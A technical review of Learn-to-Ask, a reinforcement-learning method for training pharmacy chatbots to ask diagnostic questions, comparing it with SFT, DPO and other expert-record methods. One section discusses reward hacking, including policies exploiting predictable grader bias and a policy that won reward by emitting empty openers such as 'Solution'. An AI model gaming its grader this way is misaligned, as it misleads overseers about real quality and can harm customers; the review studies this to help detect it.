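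Half credit exists because exact matches are rare at first. If every miss scored zero, many groups would have no differences in score to learn from. But a relevant, imprecise question gets a reward of 3, three quarters of the maximum, and a model can often earn that by asking something that might come up in any medical conversation.

The paper defines half credit in two ways. The formula gives it to questions that are relevant to the context, while the grader's prompt requires them to be highly relevant to an item in the target set. A graded example from AgentScope shows the difference. The customer describes a fever, nausea, a runny nose and a cough. The target set contains only a sharp, needle-like pain in the ear that had occurred twice. The model's three sampled questions are about body aches, reactions to paracetamol and a history of allergies. The grader gives all three half credit.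 Its explanation for the allergy question is that allergies are highly relevant to symptoms like the customer's, though unrelated to the ear pain.

Under the prompt's wording, the allergy question should probably have scored zero. If the grader were equally lenient in the cough example, the question would earn 3, the group's mean would also be 3, and the question's advantage would be zero instead of −0.5. Training may therefore discourage the question or not, depending on how strictly the grader applies one phrase.

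Half credit is common, judging from the published averages. Before training, 13% of the smaller model's questions got full credit on turns where it rightly continued. Since the average score was 0.50, about 74% must have received half credit and 13% nothing. After training, about 41% got full credit, 50% got half and 8% got nothing. Most of the improvement came from turning half credit into full credit, the opposite of what one would expect from a model that had settled for vague questions, though half of its questions still received only half credit.

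Under GRPO, a vague question is penalised when others in its group hit a target. It avoids the penalty only when the whole group is equally vague, as in AgentScope's example, where all three questions would have an advantage of zero. AgentJet's lower score of 0.1 for generic questions reduces the reward from 3 to 2.2 if $\beta$ is still 2, which increases the penalty in mixed groups but changes nothing in a uniformly vague group. AgentJet's grader also scores ambiguous questions at or near zero, which could help against tangled combinations if the grader detects them.

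### Learning the grader's mistakes

Squared error treats a random mistake and a predictable one alike, but training doesn't. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise:

$$\text{score} = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

The noise, $\epsilon$, helps some answers and hurts others, so it tends to cancel over many samples. The bias, $B$, consistently favours certain kinds of answer, such as long or flattering ones, and a policy can learn to produce them. In this model, reward hacking occurs when training raises $B$ while true quality stagnates or falls. One pharmacy grader might give half credit to a random tenth of misses, and another might give it to every question about allergies. The two could have the same squared error, but a policy could exploit only the second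 grader's error, because it is predictable.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) measured such a divergence with a reward for each action. The task was ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The reward came from a model that had been trained on 10,000 attempts at the game and estimated how well an attempt would turn out after a given action. A policy with 3 billion parameters then trained on that reward. Its success rate fell from 82% to 70% after the first 400 training steps, while the reward on validation data kept rising.

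Choudhury also trained several reward models on different parts of the data to try to expose the problem, but this failed because all their scores went up. Retraining the reward model on attempts by the improved policy worked better, and the success rate rose from 65% to 88% over three rounds.

Choudhury could see the decline because the game checks whether the mug is in the cabinet. A stored pharmacy chat offers no such check on a question that nobody asked, and AgentScope's evaluation script for Learn-to-Ask uses the same grader model as its training script. If the policy learned to score well with that grader without asking better questions, its evaluation scores would still rise. The parallel between the two cases is incomplete because Learn-to-Ask compares questions with a fixed list and has no reward model that predicts success. InversePRM, another method in Choudhury's paper, uses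 data more like Learn-to-Ask's, since it learns a step reward from expert demonstrations.

Rubric-based training uses a more similar reward. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt. A language model marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A target set is like a short rubric on which meeting any one criterion earns the full reward.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific rubrics using GRPO. They compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they asked three leading models from different companies whether the answers met the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit. With the weak grader on medical prompts, all three models rejected 39% of the new credits at first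 and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader kept improving.

Before training, the weak grader agreed with the majority of the three models on 83% of medical criteria, and the strong one on 92%. A grader can therefore look fairly accurate on ordinary answers and still make enough errors for a policy to exploit. This is a problem for any calibration on a fixed set of examples, because training changes the kinds of answers the grader scores. Alibaba's researchers add new conversations to the checked set in the live service, which addresses the problem if the additions include questions that scored well for bad reasons. However, their description focuses on ambiguous and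 low-scoring cases, and a question that successfully exploited the grader would have a high score.

In the rubric experiments, about a fifth of the more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria involved answers that were on the right topic but didn't make the required point. In the cough example, a lenient grader might similarly count "Can you tell me more about your cough?" as a direct question about phlegm. Nobody has measured how often this happens in Learn-to-Ask.

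The choice of grader looks important. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a run in which a policy collapsed into writing openers such as "Solution" with no reasoning after them. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding them even though it was comparing them with reference solutions. The paper found the same weakness across datasets, prompts and families of models. Learn-to-Ask's grader is a smaller model from the same series as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The task is different, and the format rule would deny some credit to a message with no question in it, but a reference list alone evidently doesn't make a grader hard to fool.

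Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence as Mahmoud and colleagues when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics. On a benchmark outside the training data, the training grader's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger grader's score for the same answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The researchers attribute part of the problem to generic criteria, such as "well-organized", that recur across prompts. A policy that finds an easy way to satisfy one of these criteria gets the reward on every prompt that uses it, as a pharmacy model would by always asking about allergies.

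Their remedy removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same reduced list, which keeps the comparison within a GRPO group fair. In the later part of training, this raised the scores given by the stronger grader by up to 3 points on the medical benchmark and 7 on the scientific one. Scores still declined, but more slowly. On the scientific benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points with none removed.

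The method would be hard to transfer to a pharmacy chat because it always keeps at least three criteria, and the cough example starts with only three targets. Removing the only remaining target would also leave the grader with nothing to compare a question with, even though the stop label would still be CONTINUE.

A trainer can also look for signs of hacking in the policy itself. Mahmoud and colleagues give the model the rubric, have it write ten answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. If training teaches the model to behave as though it knew the rubric, the gap should shrink. In their four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the point where the three leading models' scores peaked, so a trainer could use it to decide when to stop training. The equivalent for Learn-to-Ask would be to show the policy the target set, but that signal would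 be less reliable because part of the gap would come from facts, such as the ear pain, that no policy could infer from the context.

Better grading also doesn't fix errors in the list. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the strong grader, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete by the rubric's standards but less accurate, concise and relevant. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training, in addition to any safeguards during training. Someone could check a target set before training too, but they would need to know which questions the pharmacist should have asked.

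## What the Learn-to-Ask experiments and deployment showed

The Alibaba researchers tested Learn-to-Ask first on stored conversations and then in a live pharmacy service. After training, the models agreed with the pharmacists far more often, especially about when to stop asking questions. The evidence that customers got better advice is much weaker.

### How the offline tests worked

The researchers divided the public RealMedConv sample into 1,600 conversations for training and 400 for testing. They trained two policies, starting from the versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (7B and 32B). The larger policy started as a copy of the model that graded it.

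The test set should contain about 1,540 contexts, at just under four per conversation, with about 400 of them labeled STOP. In each context, the policy wrote one message and received a score. The next context came from the pharmacist's record, whatever the policy had asked. No model held a whole conversation in these tests, so they couldn't measure the errors that build up when a policy has to continue from its own odd questions.

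The exact-question rate is the share of a model's questions that are precisely about a target, counting only CONTINUE turns on which the model continued. Correct continuing is the model's accuracy on CONTINUE turns, and correct stopping is its accuracy on STOP turns. The average reward covers every turn and has a maximum of 4 with the experiments' weights. Each cell below gives the 7B model's result, then the 32B model's.

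| Method | Exact questions | Correct continuing | Correct stopping | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13% / 13% | 98% / 92% | 16% / 52% | 2.17 / 2.43 |
| SFT | 8% / 11% | 94% / 94% | 74% / 87% | 2.41 / 2.70 |
| DPO | 5% / 4% | 94% / 52% | 36% / 87% | 1.78 / 1.61 |
| Learn-to-Ask | 41% / 37% | 94% / 93% | 93% / 88% | 3.27 / 3.15 |

The researchers warn that a high score for continuing can mislead, because a model that never stops gets 100%. Overall accuracy has a similar problem. About 73% of turns are labeled CONTINUE, so a model that never stopped would be right about that often, close to the untrained 7B model's 75%.

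### Where the gain came from

Learn-to-Ask raised the 7B model's average reward by 1.10. The reward formula makes it possible to split this gain into parts. A correct stop earns 3 points before the format term, and 27.3% of turns have the label STOP, so better stopping contributed

$$0.273 \times (0.926 - 0.155) \times 3 \approx 0.63$$

The format score contributed another 0.29. The remaining 0.18, about a sixth of the total, came from better questions on the CONTINUE turns. The 32B model already stopped correctly about half the time before training, and its smaller gain of 0.71 was split more evenly, with 0.29 from stopping, 0.21 from format and 0.21 from questions. The average reward therefore mainly measures stopping and format, and the exact-question rate is better evidence about what the models learned to ask.

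Although training improved stopping overall, it made the smaller model end the questions too early more often, on 5.6% of CONTINUE turns instead of 2.5%. In a conversation with three such turns, the chance of stopping before the pharmacist did would rise from about 7% to 16%, if the errors are independent. The 32B model's rate fell slightly, from 8.5% to 6.7%. The reward treats stopping too early and stopping too late as equally bad, but for a customer, stopping late usually means one unnecessary question, while stopping early can mean getting a recommendation before anyone has found out what kind of cough it is.

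A model could also do fairly well at deciding when to stop by counting turns, since most of the conversations are about the same length. Suppose a third of the records had three contexts, a third had four and a third had five. A rule that ignored the text and stopped at the fourth context or later would be right on 67% of STOP turns and 89% of CONTINUE turns. Learn-to-Ask's 93% and 94% are higher, which suggests that the model used what the customer had said. But the real lengths may vary less than in this example, and the published results don't include a turn-counting baseline.

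### How fair were the comparisons with SFT and DPO?

The two baselines, SFT and DPO, used a different prompt from Learn-to-Ask. Learn-to-Ask's prompt tells the model to write exactly one question in a single sentence, offer two or three answer choices and avoid repeating earlier questions. According to the appendix, the baselines' prompt omits these instructions and tells the model only to continue the medical inquiry and output the stop marker once it has enough information. The baselines therefore lost format points under a rule that their prompt didn't mention. Format accounts for about two fifths of Learn-to-Ask's lead over SFT in average reward, on both model sizes.

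The missing instruction can't explain the difference in exact questions, though. The baselines could ask several questions in one message, which gave them more chances to match a target and should have helped them on that metric.

More puzzlingly, SFT made the questions worse. The exact-question rate fell from 13% to 8% on the 7B model and from 13% to 11% on the 32B model. A perfect copy of the pharmacist should usually score close to 1, because the pharmacist's own next question asks about something that appears in the observed future if the customer answers it. The researchers conclude that the SFT models memorised when to stop but failed to generalise in what they asked.

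The filter for standard questions is another possible explanation. The pharmacist in Alibaba Group's sample conversation opened by asking about previous medication. If the filter removed that topic from the target sets, a model that learned to open the same way would score zero for that question. The test would then penalise SFT for asking questions that the pharmacists did ask.

The learning rate may also have limited SFT. The researchers used the same rate, $5 \times 10^{-7}$, for every method to make the comparison fair, but different methods work best at different rates, and SFT often uses one at least ten times higher. The 7B model did learn at this rate, since its correct stopping rose from 16% to 74%, but it may have learned less than it could have. Grading the pharmacists' own questions would help to separate these explanations. If those questions also scored badly, the target sets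 would be part of the problem. The pharmacists' score would also show how far 41% is from expert performance on this metric, but the researchers don't report it.

DPO was at a greater disadvantage because each training pair contrasted the pharmacist's message with a deliberately irrelevant one. Almost any sensible medical question is better than an irrelevant message, so the pairs contain little information about which sensible question to ask, or how many. The DPO models' format scores were 0.19 and 0.18, so fewer than a fifth of their messages fully met the format rule.

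The pairs may also explain why the 32B model stopped too early on 48% of CONTINUE turns after DPO. The researchers blame the method itself, on the grounds that a single preference can't teach both what to ask and when to stop. But if the pharmacist's last turn became a stop marker in the pairs, as it did elsewhere in the experiments, the marker was sometimes the preferred answer and never the rejected one. Nothing in the data would then have discouraged the model from stopping early. (The appendix's formula for a DPO example also gives the customer's message as the preferred answer, presumably a misprint for the pharmacist's.)

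A stronger DPO baseline would have used better rejected answers. On a CONTINUE turn, the preferred answer could be a question that hits a target, and the rejected answer could be a relevant question that misses or a premature stop. These pairs would use the same target sets and stop labels as Learn-to-Ask, so the comparison would show whether reinforcement learning adds anything when both methods have the same hindsight labels, which the published experiments don't show.

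### Changing the reward and the training algorithm

The researchers also trained versions of Learn-to-Ask with parts of the reward missing, and versions with other reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Version | Exact questions | Correct stopping | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward, GRPO | 41% / 37% | 93% / 88% | 3.27 / 3.15 |
| No question score | 19% / 19% | 87% / 91% | 3.06 / 3.12 |
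| No stop score | 34% / 26% | 2% / 33% | 2.35 / 2.52 |
| Scores added, not multiplied | 38% / 37% | 95% / 88% | 3.20 / 3.19 |
| Full reward, GSPO | 31% / 32% | 94% / 86% | 3.16 / 3.12 |
| Full reward, CISPO | 47% / 49% | 94% / 89% | 3.36 / 3.29 |

The version without a question score provides the best evidence that the target sets affect what the model asks. It trained on the same contexts with the same stop labels, but its reward didn't depend on the content of the questions. Its exact-question rate was 19% at both model sizes, about half that of the full method. It seems to have used the shorter prompt from the SFT and DPO baselines, but it still got a format score of 0.92 because its reward included the format term. The instruction missing from that prompt evidently matters little when the reward enforces the same rule.

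On the 32B model, this version's exact-question rate was half the full method's, but its average reward was only 0.03 lower, so comparing average rewards would barely reveal the difference.

For the version without a stop score, the researchers also removed every STOP turn from the training data and every mention of stopping from the prompt, so the model had no opportunity to learn when to stop. They take the resulting collapse as confirmation that the reward needs both parts, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. A more informative test would have changed only the reward and kept the STOP turns and the instruction about stopping.

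The difference between multiplying and adding the scores was 0.07 on the 7B model and 0.04, in the opposite direction, on the 32B model. Chance alone could produce differences this small. Judging from the published scores, the rewards of individual messages have a standard deviation of about 1.1, so each average over 1,540 contexts has a standard error of roughly 0.03, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.04. This estimate treats the two averages as independent, and comparing the models context by context could be more precise. But results might also vary between training runs, and the table gives only one figure for each version.

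The choice of training algorithm made a larger difference. CISPO, from the AI company MiniMax, raised the exact-question rate to 47% on the 7B model and 49% on the 32B model, while GSPO did slightly worse than GRPO. The algorithms differ in how they correct for the policy changing slightly between writing a group of messages and finishing its training on them. GRPO multiplies each token's contribution by a ratio, the token's new probability divided by its old one, and drops the token from the update if the ratio moves too far in the direction the update is pushing. CISPO limits the ratio but keeps the token. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole message.

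The CISPO result casts doubt on the researchers' explanation for why the larger model did worse than the smaller one in the main table. They suggest that 1,600 conversations were too few to make use of the larger model's capacity. But when it was trained on the same conversations with CISPO, its exact-question rate was 12 points higher than with GRPO and slightly above the smaller model's. Its average reward remained lower, so the amount of data may still matter, but much of the shortfall in its questions seems to have come from the algorithm or its settings. The researchers used the same learning rate for both sizes, which may have suited the smaller model better.

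### Agreement with the pharmacists and quality of care

All these scores measure agreement with labels inferred from the pharmacists' records, so the test applies the training objective to new conversations. Using new conversations rules out simple memorisation of the training chats, but the scores don't show that the targets were worth asking about. A pointless question gets full marks if it comes from the record, while a useful one that the pharmacist never asked gets zero. The researchers describe the metrics as proxies, which they adopted because they had no realistic simulated customer.

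The public sample covers only 20 mild conditions, out of the hundreds of conditions in Alibaba Group's original data, so it is poorly suited to testing whether a model recognises the rare customer who needs a doctor instead of a pharmacy. It also omits medicine names, so nobody can use the records to check whether a model's questions would have led to the right product. The dataset's terms exclude clinical use, including training systems for real diagnosis or treatment.

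A rising reward doesn't guarantee even readable language. AgentJet's tutorial interprets its rising reward curve as a sign that the questions are becoming clearer. Halfway through training, the model's message about the midge bite still contained a nonsense word. After training, it ended in stray punctuation and offered the answer "No pain but small swollen spots persist day after incident". The tutorial refers readers to the original research for results on larger models, so this example may come from a small one, and it is weak evidence about the models in the table. But the format score depends only on the number of questions, and the content score depends mostly on their subject, so a garbled question about the right symptom can earn a good deal of reward.

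The researchers checked for side effects by running the trained models on nine public benchmarks covering medical tasks, safety, instruction following and speed. Most scores stayed level or rose slightly. The 7B model got worse at MedHallu, which tests whether a model can detect false medical statements, and the researchers advise monitoring this in real use. This drop doesn't mean the model asks worse questions, but it would matter more in a service where the same model also explains the medicine it recommends.

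### Four weeks in a live service

The deployed model runs in Medication AI Assistant, a service that asks customers about their symptoms and recommends over-the-counter medicines. The researchers reported in October 2025 that it had thousands of users a day. For deployment, they trained on a private dataset with ten times as many conditions as the public one and more than 100 times its size, which implies over 200,000 conversations. They chose the 32B model because it clearly outperformed the 7B model at that scale. The deployed model was therefore trained differently from both models in the offline tests.

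The researchers sent a substantial share of the service's traffic to the new model for four weeks, while the previous production model served a control group. They report that the new model gathered complete information in 93% of cases and that 88% of its questions were good. Its customers were also 1.87 times as likely to make a purchase after a conversation as customers in historical data from a parallel service with human staff.

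The researchers give no results for the control group, which used the previous model, so readers can't tell whether that model achieved 60% completeness or 92%. Comparing it with the new model could have provided the strongest evidence in the project. If the service assigned customers at random, the two groups would have been alike apart from the model, and any clear difference in results would have been due to it.

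The researchers call the completeness and good-question rates the online analogues of correct stopping and question quality, but they can't be the same measurements. The offline scores depend on what a pharmacist did later in the record, and a live chat with a model has no pharmacist, so someone or something has to judge directly whether a question was good. The researchers mention both automated and human checks but don't explain the criteria. The offline exact-question rate for a model of the same size was only 37%, although about 91% of its questions got at least half credit. The live good-question rate of 88% may well include questions that were relevant but imprecise.

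### Purchases and human advisers

The purchase figure comes from outside the controlled part of the test. It compares customers during a four-week period with customers who used a different service earlier. The customers, season, prices, range of medicines and waiting time could all have differed.

Differences between customers could produce the whole effect. Suppose that some customers already know what they want and buy something 60% of the time, while others are worried or unsure and buy 20% of the time. If the first kind prefer a chatbot that replies at once, they might make up 80% of the model's customers and 20% of the human service's. The purchase rates would then be

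$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.52 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.28$$

The first rate is 1.86 times the second, even though the model and the human staff do equally well with each kind of customer. These numbers are invented, and the model may account for much of the real difference. To find out, the service would have to randomly assign customers to the model or a human during the same weeks.

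Even a randomised comparison of purchases would measure sales rather than whether customers got the right medicine. In the pharmacist's cough chat, an antacid was the right recommendation, but buying cough syrup would also have counted as a purchase. Some customers should buy nothing because they need to see a doctor or already have a suitable medicine at home. A model that failed to recognise these customers would sell more than one that did. Purchases could also rise because the conversation was quicker and fewer customers gave up, which is a benefit but has little to do with choosing the right medicine. Better evidence would come from asking customers a few days later whether their symptoms had improved, whether the medicine had caused problems and whether they had needed a doctor.

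The researchers argue that the live results show their offline metrics to be good proxies for success. But results from a single model show only that high offline scores and good live results occurred together. Showing that the metrics predict success would require comparing several models with different offline scores, to see whether those with higher scores also served customers better. The service already had two models in the live test, so the researchers could have started by scoring the previous one offline and publishing both sets of live results.

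The claims about human experts have also changed. In October 2025, the researchers described the deployed model as superior to human experts in their abstract but comparable to them in their conclusion. The abstract of the ICML version of *Grounded in Reality* says instead that the agent surpassed an internal expert baseline under professional audit and that the method brought consistent improvements across multiple datasets and model sizes, but it gives no figures for either result. The summary for general readers calls the baseline "an existing expert system", which could mean either software or a service staffed by experts.

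Unlike the offline metrics, a professional auditor could credit a good question that no pharmacist in the log asked, and could object to a conversation that reached a recommendation without any question about allergies. To compare the model fairly with human advisers, auditors would need to judge both on similar customers, without knowing which conversations came from the model.

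## Other ways to draw a reward from expert records

Learn-to-Ask scores a question against everything the expert went on to find out. Other methods compare the model only with the expert's next step, train a second model to recognise expert steps, or continue a conversation in ways the record doesn't contain. Researchers have mostly tested them on mathematics, programming and customer service, where a program can check the final result. These tests can therefore show whether a higher reward led to better work, which the pharmacy logs could not.

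### Matching the expert's next step

The simplest rule rewards the model for writing what the expert wrote next. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to solutions of hard mathematics problems by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, which came in numbered steps. The policy sees the problem and the expert's steps so far, reasons privately, and then writes the next step. Its reward is the similarity between that step and the expert's:

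$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

$T$ is the combined length of the two texts, and $M$ is the length of the text they share. To compute $M$, a program finds the longest passage that appears in both texts, looks for more matches on either side of it, and adds up the lengths. Identical texts score 1, texts with nothing in common score 0, and output in the wrong format scores −1. The private reasoning isn't scored, so the policy can reach the expert's step in its own way.

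This gives partial credit for matching wording rather than meaning. Suppose the pharmacist's next question is "Do you have a fever?" A program that counts shared words would give "Do you have a cat?" a score of $2 \times 4 / 10 = 0.8$, because four of its five words match, and "Is your temperature raised?" a score of 0. An equation with one wrong digit would score almost as well as the correct one. SFT's problem with order also remains, because a question the pharmacist asked one turn later gets credit only for words it happens to share with the next question.

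The rule still worked better than SFT on mathematics. Deng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 problems and averaged its scores on competition tests.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| SFT on the expert's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| SFT on the expert's final solutions | 16.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 24.5 |
| Similarity to the whole solution | 25.9 |
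| Similarity to each step | 27.6 |

The last figure may be too high, because the seven scores behind it average 26.9. The other averages in the table match their scores, so one of the seven is probably a misprint. Some of the tests are also very small. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems, the model improved from 13.3% to 16.7%, a gain of one problem.

Much of the gain depended on which steps the researchers trained on. They dropped any step on which the policy's attempts all earned nearly the same reward, because GRPO learns little from such a group. Without this filter, the average was 24.7, almost the same as before training. Showing the policy the title of the step it had to write also helped. That title comes from what the expert did next, and a model solving a new problem has to generate the title itself.

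In a second experiment, Deng and colleagues cut 5,000 records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet repairing software into 134,000 steps. When given the files that needed changing, the trained model fixed 14.8% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues. SWE-Gym-7B, which had the same starting point but was trained by supervised fine-tuning, fixed 8.4%. The researchers call this a direct and fair comparison, but SWE-Gym-7B dates from 2024, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet existed, so it must have learned from different records, and some of the difference may be due to better data.

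### Accepting equivalent actions

A checker that recognises different ways of doing the same thing would avoid the problem with wording. *PivotRL* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and UC Berkeley, gives a reward of 1 to any action that such a checker accepts in place of the expert's, and 0 to all others. The checker depends on the task. For terminal commands, it combines a format check, a text-similarity measure and a language model that judges whether the two commands are interchangeable. In the cough chat, such a checker would accept "When did it start?" instead of "How long have you had it?" but would probably reject the question about phlegm. The reward still depends on one step of the observed future.

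PivotRL also selects which turns to train on. Before training, the starting model attempts each recorded turn several times. The trainer keeps a turn only if some attempts succeed and others fail, and the average success rate is fairly low. On two of the benchmarks, 71% of randomly sampled turns gave no learning signal, because the attempts either all succeeded or all failed.

The researchers compared PivotRL with SFT on the same records, starting from a 30-billion-parameter model. They trained a separate model for each kind of task.

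| Benchmark | Before training | SFT | PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 44.35 | 58.44 | 63.81 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 19.07 | 37.40 | 32.67 |
| Terminal-Bench (terminal commands) | 5.42 | 13.75 | 20.00 |
| BrowseComp (searching the web) | 2.50 | 1.50 | 11.30 |

Versions of the method with parts removed were also tested on τ²-Bench. The version with the checker but no turn selection scored 59.68. The version with exact matching and no turn selection scored 57.34, slightly below SFT. The paper attributes the 57.34 to removing the checker, but that version also lacked turn selection. Replacing exact matching with the checker, which accepts equivalent actions, added 2.3 points, and then selecting turns added another 4.1. Nobody tested exact matching on the selected turns, so the checker's contribution to the full method is unknown.

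SFT may have won on SWE-Bench because the checker for that benchmark compares only tool names, such as search, open, edit or run. A policy that edits the wrong file gets the same reward as one that edits the right file, whereas SFT also trains on the choice of file and the content of the edit. The paper doesn't test this explanation. Even this crude reward raised the score by more than 13 points, so learning which kind of operation comes next evidently helped.

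Training on single turns also takes less practice than training on complete tasks. PivotRL reached 32.67% on SWE-Bench after 133,000 turns, while reinforcement learning on complete tasks needed about 542,000. PivotRL's count omits the attempts it used to select turns and the effort of producing the expert records.

PivotRL's clearest advantage over SFT was that it preserved the models' other abilities. On eight benchmarks unrelated to the training, SFT lowered the average score by 9.83 points, while PivotRL raised it by 0.21. In the worst case, SFT on terminal commands reduced the model's score on the 2025 AIME from 86.04 to 21.56. The model trained with PivotRL on the same records scored 82.92.

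A theorem in *PivotRL* suggests why. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the starting model chooses an acceptable action in some context, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for drifting away from that model. The best policy under this reward and penalty chooses an acceptable action with probability

$$q = \frac{\rho\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - \rho + \rho\, e^{1/\beta}}$$

With $\rho$ at 0.2 and $\beta$ at 0.5, $q$ is about 0.65. Training doesn't change the relative odds among the acceptable actions or among the unacceptable ones. If the model was three times as likely to use one wording of the duration question as another, it still would be after training. SFT instead shifts probability towards the single wording in the record. The theorem describes an ideal policy in one context, but training a real network can also change its behaviour in other contexts, so the eight benchmarks are stronger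 evidence than the proof.

NVIDIA used PivotRL in one stage of training Nemotron-3-Super, a large language model. The model's τ²-Bench score rose from 48 to 64 during that stage, but it also included other kinds of reinforcement learning.

### Telling expert steps from the model's own

Both of these methods need a rule for what counts as a match. Inverse reinforcement learning can do without one by training a second model to tell the expert's steps from the policy's, then rewarding the policy for steps that look like the expert's. InversePRM, the second method in Choudhury's paper, learns a function $Q(s, a)$ that estimates the total reward still to come after action $a$ in context $s$. The reward for one step is the part of this total that doesn't come from later steps:

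$$\Delta = Q(s, a) - \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next context, $a'$ is the action that the current policy would take there, and $\gamma$ is a factor that discounts later rewards. The logistic function $\sigma(\Delta)$ turns the difference into a probability that the step came from the expert. Expert steps have the label 1 and the policy's steps have the label 0, and training minimises the usual loss for telling two classes apart:

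$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\log(1 - \sigma(\Delta))\big]$$

(The paper has a plus sign before the second term, presumably a misprint, since it would train the function to classify the policy's steps as the expert's.) The policy then learns to choose actions with a high $Q$ and makes new attempts at the task. Its new steps join the examples labeled 0, and the cycle repeats.

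Choudhury tested this on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. An expert language model with 8 billion parameters supplied 10,000 demonstrations, and the policy was a model with 3 billion. SFT on the demonstrations achieved a success rate of 63.4%. InversePRM achieved 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two, close to the expert's 91.0%, although its reward never included whether the policy had won. Choudhury's explanation is that an SFT policy can't recover once it strays from the expert's path, while InversePRM lets the policy make mistakes in the game and learn from what follows.

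The demonstrations seem to have sped up learning without improving the final result. AgentPRM, Choudhury's method that learns from wins and losses without an expert, trailed InversePRM after one round, winning 73.9% of the 134 games. After two rounds it won 85.8%, one game fewer than InversePRM.

InversePRM would be harder to use with a pharmacy log, because the policy can't make fresh attempts without a customer to answer it. A trainer could instead compare single messages that the policy and the pharmacist wrote from the same recorded context, but the policy would then never receive answers to its own questions. The labels also mark every difference from the expert as a fault. If pharmacists write shorter sentences than the model does, the reward function can use sentence length to tell their messages apart, and the policy will earn reward for being brief. A useful question that only the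 model asks gets the label 0.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, applied the same idea to mathematics and programming, where an attempt is just a text and needs no environment. For each problem, they collected four solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A reward model scores every token, and its training raises the average score of the expert's solutions and lowers that of the policy's failed attempts. In theory, the comparison should be with attempts by the best possible policy for the current reward, but nobody can sample from that policy. The method therefore gives each failed attempt $\tau$ a weight of

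$$w = \frac{\exp(r(\tau))}{\pi(\tau)}$$

where $r(\tau)$ is its score and $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy writes it. An attempt counts for more if it scores well but the policy seldom produces it.

In the main experiments, however, the policy's reward was the correctness of its final answer plus 0.05 or 0.1 times the learned score. The researchers also treated the policy's correct attempts as further expert examples, which made training much more stable. Both steps require a way to check answers.

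On mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with this mixture averaged 33.5, compared with 31.7 for reinforcement learning on correctness alone. The paper's text gives the gain as 2.8 points, but the averages in its table differ by 1.8. About three quarters of that 1.8-point difference came from two problems on the 2024 AIME. The results were clearer for a 4-billion-parameter model, where the mixture raised the score from 38.4 to 41.6 on mathematics and from 35.5 to 39.8 on programming, compared with correctness alone.

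In another version, the policy received only the learned reward. The smaller model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 46.0 to 59.6. Rewarding correct answers alone had raised it to 63.6, so the learned reward recovered most of that gain.

A reward model can also score work on problems that no expert has solved. Wu and colleagues froze their reward model and used it to train a new policy on a different set of mathematics problems, without checking any answers. The policy did about as well as one rewarded for correct answers. A target set can't be reused like this, because it applies to only one point in one customer's chat. Learn-to-Ask can train on a new customer's chat only if an expert has finished it.

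### Trying other questions

None of these methods can show what would have happened if the expert had asked a different question, because the record lacks the customer's replies to other questions. Some researchers therefore generate those replies. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, by Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, evaluates a clarifying question by simulating the turns that follow it.

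Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, replaced the simulated user with a fixed collection of documents. Their method, Q&D, trains a model to write the search queries needed to answer a complicated question. It starts from the model's own runs, so it needs no expert record. The trainer returns to one step of a run, samples eight alternative queries there, and lets the model continue from each until it stops. Everything before that step is the same, so differences in what follows come from the query or from chance in the later steps.

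The trainer then forms pairs of queries and prefers the one with the better continuation, judged first by whether the run answered the original question, then by how soon it found all the required evidence, and then by how much evidence each turn added. Correct answers decided only 6% of the pairs. The trainer trains the model on these pairs with DPO. It also adds pairs that rank asking above stopping whenever evidence is still missing.

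This works because the benchmarks specify which paragraphs a good answer requires. On MuSiQue, whose questions need the longest chains of searches, the trained model found 89.5% of the required evidence, compared with 78.3% for the same model when only prompted and given the same number of searches. The gains on two other benchmarks were 7.0 and 5.0 points. The answers didn't detectably improve. The researchers estimate that the extra evidence on MuSiQue should have raised answer scores by about 4.3 points, slightly less than their sample could detect. Collecting more information may therefore have only a small effect on the final result, and a target set also measures the information collected.

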